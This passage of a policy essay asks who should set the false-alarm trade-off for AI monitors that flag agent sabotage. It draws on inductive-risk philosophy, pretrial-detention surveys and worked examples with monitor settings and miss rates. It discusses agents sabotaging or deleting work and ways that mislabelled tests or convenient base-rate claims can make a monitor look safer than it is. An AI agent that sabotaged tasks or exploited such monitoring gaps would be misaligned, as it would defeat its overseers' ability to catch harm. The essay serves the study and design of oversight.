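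Rudner had foreseen this answer. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and that accepting any hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered this one of the weightiest objections to his view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

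*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists run this risk before they reach a conclusion, whenever they choose a method, classify data or interpret results, and that when they can foresee that an error would harm people, they should take that harm into account.

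Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to rats. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. The third time, in 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted. Their count led Maine to relax its rules. Dioxin looks safer if a pathologist treats every doubtful growth as harmless, and more dangerous if they treat every one as cancer. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

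Douglas's point counts against Jeffrey's division of labour, since a regulator who receives only the final tumour rate can't see how the pathologists handled the doubtful slides. Douglas limits her argument by saying that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it.

### Values inside a monitor's score

The people who label a monitor's training examples are in the pathologists' position. Suppose a developer has 1,000 past sessions that closely resemble a new one. Ten were plainly sabotage, and another 30 were doubtful, such as deletions that the user might have wanted. If the labellers count the doubtful sessions as sabotage, the monitor will learn to give the new session a 4% chance of sabotage. If they count them as harmless, it will learn to give a 1% chance. A deployer with a cut-off of 2% would review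 the session in the first case and ignore it in the second. The labellers' choice therefore determines whether the session is reviewed, even though the deployer believes that it is applying its own values.

A system for allocating donated kidneys shows how far one can separate values from probabilities. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from dead donors are never transplanted, often because they deteriorate while staff offer them to one patient after another in order of priority. Skipping the order can save a kidney, but it is unfair to the patients who lose their turn. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built models that estimate the chance that a patient accepts a kidney within the first 100 offers. They used a separate number for how bad an unnecessary skip is compared with a possible waste, and set it at 0.5.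 This corresponds to an R of 2, so the system recommends skipping the order when the chance of early acceptance is below two thirds. Somebody with different values could change the 0.5 and keep the models.

The researchers still had to choose 0.5 for their main results, a cut-off of 100 offers and a 99% confidence level. But their system handles uncertainty sensibly, deciding only when the uncertainty in its estimates couldn't change the decision. It resolved 93.5% of the test cases and deferred the rest for individual review, with a more complex model standing in for the human reviewer. A developer could use this method for the doubtful labels. If the developer reported a range of 1% to 4%, a deployer with a cut-off of 2% would know that the session needs a person's judgement.

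A monitor that has to block a command within seconds can't send the customer a probability and wait for an answer, so somebody must set the cut-off beforehand. Scientists who advise governments face similar practical pressure. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends its conclusion for advisers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results.

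Jeffrey's advice is still worth following, because a score with a stated range leaves more for other people to decide than a bare flag does. But better statistics won't settle what the ratio should be. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright reply to a critic who wanted to keep values out of risk assessment, arguing that some trade-offs in inquiry can't be resolved by any formal method. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) takes the same view of decision thresholds, which reflect how the decision-maker weighs the possible outcomes. Finding the threshold that fits a given R is technical work, although the labels involve value judgements. Choosing R is entirely a value judgement, and an engineer's opinion on it deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

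### What makes a claim a good one

*Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) asks who should set the trade-off between false positives and false negatives when courts use predictions about people. For AI monitors, five tests seem reasonable for deciding who should set it.

People who are harmed by both false alarms and missed scheming have their own reason to weigh the two errors properly. Whoever sets the ratio also needs to know what the monitor can do and what the agent's task involves. Their income should not depend on which ratio they choose. They should be accountable to the people they harm, who should be able to demand reasons and have some way to get the decision changed. They should also be able to revise the ratio as fast as circumstances change.

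These tests can conflict. Anyone affected by the ratio has an interest in how it is set, and a person with no interest may not care enough to get it right. Most importantly, the person's interest should cover both false alarms and missed scheming. A user who would lose an afternoon to a false alarm and a week's work if the monitor missed a deletion has a balanced interest, but a manager whose bonus depends only on how quickly agents finish their tasks does not.

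The tests also don't determine whose losses count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Developers, users, regulators and affected outsiders often want different things, so a monitor that works as designed may suit one group and fail another.

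### The developer

The developer knows its own monitor far better than any other candidate does, and can revise the threshold much faster. It can compare flags from thousands of customers, notice that a new model has shifted the scores, and change the threshold the same day.

The weakness of the developer's claim is that the developer may not bear the full harm of a miss. Suppose a missed act does $1 million of harm in total, most of it to the deployer's customers and $50,000 of it to the developer in lost business. A false alarm costs the developer $100 in annoyed customers and the deployer another $50 in lost time. The developer's own R is then 500 ($50,000 / $100), while R for everybody together is about 6,700 ($1 million / $150). A developer that looked after its own interests would choose a much less sensitive setting than the one that does the least total harm. It can also choose one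 that is too sensitive, if stopping a conversation costs it little and the deployer a great deal.

Making developers pay for the harm would narrow the gap. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) works out the best classification threshold for a system whose errors expose its owner to liability, including the risk of rare but very large losses. But if victims could prove only one case in ten, a developer would expect to pay just $100,000 for each act that caused $1 million of harm. Liability works worst for a catastrophe, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay for a trillion dollars of damage and has little financial reason to consider the part it can't pay. Heavy penalties for misses alone could also lead developers to report defensively, as banks have.

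Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, objects on principle to developers overseeing their own AI systems. He argues that this isn't governance, just as a football team that referees its own match isn't refereeing. He grants that serious oversight needs deep access that only the provider now has, so he proposes an outside layer of judgement that would be connected to the system while it runs and open to inspection.

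The comparison with a referee is a convincing argument against letting a developer certify that its own monitor works. It is a weaker argument against letting the developer adjust the monitor, since even a strictly supervised airline maintains its own aircraft. Companies also sometimes act against their immediate interests, as OpenAI did when it paused internal use of a model. The developer therefore has the best claim to tune the threshold but a poor claim to choose R, particularly when the harm falls on outsiders.

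### Deployers and users

Jeffrey's argument supports letting the people who use the agent set the ratio. They know whether a folder holds the only copy of a contract or last year's party photographs, and they lose time when a false alarm stops the work. A developer that sets one threshold for all users is like a scientist who gives the same verdict on the vaccine whether it is for children or monkeys.

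Deployers and users don't always want the same thing, though. An employee on a deadline has to put up with the interruptions, while the employer bears most of the damage from a leak. The employee could sensibly prefer a lenient monitor and the employer a strict one, which is a good reason to let an organisation's administrators overrule individual staff.

Neither has a good claim to decide about harm to outsiders. If an accountancy firm's agent can read its clients' tax records, a lenient monitor saves the firm time but puts the clients' privacy at risk. The clients don't choose the setting and will probably never know it. If a customer turns the monitor off, other users of the same model may also miss a warning about a fault in it.

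Users have a strong claim over risks to their own work, but it weakens as more of the harm falls on others. A defender of user choice could answer that people often take risks with other people's property, and that contracts and data protection law already deal with the results. That is a fair answer for ordinary losses, where the clients can sue and a court can put a price on the damage. It works badly when nobody can trace the harm to the agent, or when no payment could make up for it.

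### Outside evaluators

An evaluator that sells no agents loses nothing when a monitor looks bad. It can test several developers' monitors on the same cases, which no developer can do for its rivals, and it can check whether the labels are fair. On LaCroix's account, even when two parties have the same goals, one can go wrong because the other has information it lacks. So such an evaluator would be useful even if every developer had impeccable values.

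Nobody has authorised an evaluator to decide how many interrupted sessions a prevented leak is worth. Its staff may worry more than most people about catastrophe, or about losing access to the companies they examine. A bank's auditor doesn't usually decide how much risk the bank should take, and it seems right that an evaluator shouldn't set the false alarm ratio either.

An evaluator can't easily avoid choosing a value ratio, because calling a miss rate "too high" already applies one. It can avoid most of the problem by reporting which setting is best for each range of R, as decision curve analysis does. Readers could then look up the setting that fits their own values instead of accepting the evaluator's.

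### Regulators and legislatures

An elected legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, has authority that an evaluator lacks. It can count harm to people who have no contract with the developer or the deployer. It can also hold all competitors to the same rule. Without a common rule, a developer that makes its monitor more sensitive may lose impatient customers to a competitor, so each developer may settle for a lower R than it would choose if the others had to match it.

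However, governments are slow and know less than the companies. England took eight years to begin lowering its threshold for bowel cancer screening, whereas companies release new AI models every few months. A threshold written into law would probably be out of date before it took effect.

Officials also have their own bias. In UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, the economist Megan Stevenson describes the incentives of judges who decide whether to jail someone before trial. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the newspapers may report it and the judge may even lose the job, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have done no harm. A regulator would be in much the same position, because the public would blame it for a disaster but not for many needless interruptions.

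Both problems are smaller if the regulator sets values, such as how many false alarms a prevented leak is worth, but not the threshold. That number doesn't change merely because a developer releases a new model, so a legislature could review it every few years without falling behind. The legislature could also reduce the bias towards caution by publishing an estimate of how many false alarms each rule will cause and who will pay for them.

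### Asking people to compare harms

A public body that sets a value ratio should find out what the public thinks, but people tend to answer carelessly when asked for a ratio directly. It is better to ask them to compare two harms, imagining that either could happen to them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to compare a spell in jail with being the victim of a crime in this way. They did so because American constitutional law allows courts to detain people before trial when public safety outweighs their liberty, but doesn't say how to compare the two.

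Respondents began by listing what would be hard about each experience. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and being burgled. Those who preferred jail faced a longer sentence in the next question. After a few such choices, they stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They did the same for robbery and serious assault. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault.

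If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, jailing someone for a month does more good than harm only if it prevents at least one such assault on average. Jailing someone for two weeks does so only if they have at least a 50% chance of committing one in that time. Stevenson and Mayson cite a widely used risk assessment tool whose highest risk group has a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one offence, doing about 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

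According to The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, nearly a third of the respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and this group's median answers were almost the same as everyone else's. That makes it less likely that the others imagined jail inaccurately. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, by Stevenson, Mayson and two other researchers, acknowledges that people may still misjudge experiences they haven't had. It also says that the method leaves out harm to families and communities, and that it isn't obvious whose answers should count most.

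The survey's wording also contains a value judgement. Stevenson explains that if the questions had been about a stranger in jail, respondents would have assumed that he had done something wrong and cared less about his suffering. Asking people about themselves gives the detainee and the victim equal weight. The authors defend this because the law presumes the detainee innocent. That is a good reason, but someone who thinks an arrested person deserves less concern would reject the survey's conclusion even while accepting all the answers.

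A public body could use the same method for AI monitors. It might ask users how many afternoons of lost work would be as bad as having an agent send their private records to a stranger. Suppose the median answer is 30. If an afternoon is four hours and a false alarm wastes two minutes, the leak is as bad as 3,600 false alarms. This conversion assumes that small harms add up across people. Some would say that 3,600 people who each lose two minutes have suffered nothing comparable to one person's leak, and would want a much higher R.

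The method is weakest for the worst outcomes, because nobody can usefully imagine a catastrophe as a personal experience and trade it against afternoons. Longer deliberation may suit those cases better. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, a personal essay, cites Ireland's citizens' assembly, in which 99 randomly chosen people heard evidence on abortion before a national referendum. It recommends a similar body for foundational questions about AI, such as what counts as harm, and would delegate decisions that depend on context. The essay offers little evidence that this would work for technical questions, but that matters less here because choosing a value ratio is mostly not a technical question.

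### Dividing the decision

It makes sense to split the job, because each candidate is good at a different part of it. Some writers propose parts of such a split. Mayson and Stevenson want laws to state which harm, at what probability and over what period, justifies detention. Duffey proposes that institutions set the limits within which an AI system may act, but doesn't specify which ones. The arrangement below is this report's own proposal for AI monitors, and no country's law now requires anything like it.

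| Part of the decision | Who makes it | When they revise it |
|---|---|---|
| The value ratio or maximum miss rate for each class of harm | A public body, after consulting the public | Every few years |
| The threshold that meets it | The developer | With each new model, or sooner |
| Whether the error rates and labels are accurate | An independent evaluator | After each important change |
| A stricter setting for particular work | The deployer or user | At any time |

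The public body would publish its figures, while the developer could show the exact threshold to the evaluator in confidence. If the developer discovered a new kind of sabotage, it could tighten a threshold at once, because delay would be dangerous. It would need the evaluator's agreement before loosening one, because that is the change it has most to gain from.

### An electricity network

Suppose an electricity company runs 2,000 agent sessions a day to maintain the software that controls its network. The public body has ruled that where sabotage could harm essential services, a monitor may miss no more than 10% of it in the evaluator's tests. The developer offers three monitor settings.

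| Setting | Sabotage caught | False alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Medium | 85% | 1% | 20 |
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 100 |

Only the strict setting complies. If the company holds every flagged change until review and has one reviewer, who can read 24 flags a day, the backlog will grow by about 76 changes a day. Eventually a manager will start approving changes unread. The monitor's official miss rate would still be 5%, but the network could be less safe than it was at the medium setting, where the reviewer read everything. The rule therefore has to cover the whole process, from the flag to the reviewer's decision. To comply, the company would have to employ five reviewers or limit its agents to about 480 sessions a day.

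The public body could have set a value ratio instead, but a developer could exploit the uncertainty about how common sabotage is. With an R of 20,000, the strict setting is worth using if one session in 10,000 contains sabotage, because each extra catch brings about 4,000 false alarms. If the rate is one in 100,000, it brings about 40,000, and the medium setting is better. Nobody can check either estimate, so the developer could pick whichever one justified the setting it preferred. A maximum miss rate doesn't depend on how common sabotage is, but it ignores false alarms, so a body that hadn't seen the table might demand that monitors catch 99% of sabotage without realising how many more interruptions that would cause.

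The evaluator's tests could also make a monitor look safer than it is. If the monitor misses 5 of 100 test cases, its true miss rate on cases of that kind could be as high as 11% because the sample is small. With 10 misses in 200, that figure falls to about 9%, just low enough to show that the monitor complies. The evaluator should label the cases itself, since a developer could lower its miss rate by classifying the doubtful ones as harmless. Even then, the result would be weak evidence of how well the monitor catches sabotage unlike anything in the test. If no monitor can meet the limit with the reviewers available, the company should keep agents away from the control software.

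### A marketing team's files

The same developer's agents also sort files for a marketing team, in 1,000 sessions a day. About one a day includes a careless deletion, which costs $500 to fix from a backup. A false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time, so R is 100. People notice when their files disappear, so the company can measure the base rate, and a value ratio works better here than a maximum miss rate.

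| Setting | Deletions caught | False alarms a day | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 0.5 | – |
| Default | 80% | 5 | About 23 |
| Strict | 95% | 40 | About 233 |

If the public body sets R at 100 for damage that a backup can repair, the developer should choose the default setting. A colleague who keeps the only copies of signed contracts might lose $5,000 if they were deleted. That person's R is 1,000, and the arrangement rightly lets them switch to the strict setting.

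But stricter settings can harm other people. If the whole team switched and its flags went to a shared reviewer, the extra 35 flags a day would take that reviewer more than a full workday to check and would displace flags from riskier work. The extra flags should therefore go back to the people who asked for the stricter setting.

The ban on looser settings also restricts users who put nobody else at risk. Someone who works only on disposable copies might lose $50 from a deletion, which makes R 10 and the lenient setting the best choice, but the ban forbids it. If the interruptions are annoying enough, that person may switch to an agent with no monitor. The public body could allow looser settings where an agent can reach only the user's own disposable files.

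That exception would depend on an honest account of what the agent can reach. Marketing teams often hold customer lists, and an agent that gains access to one can do a much more serious class of harm, even if its job is still to sort files. The class should therefore change whenever the agent's permissions do. A company that wants fewer interruptions has a reason to understate those permissions, so the evaluator would have to check the access records directly.
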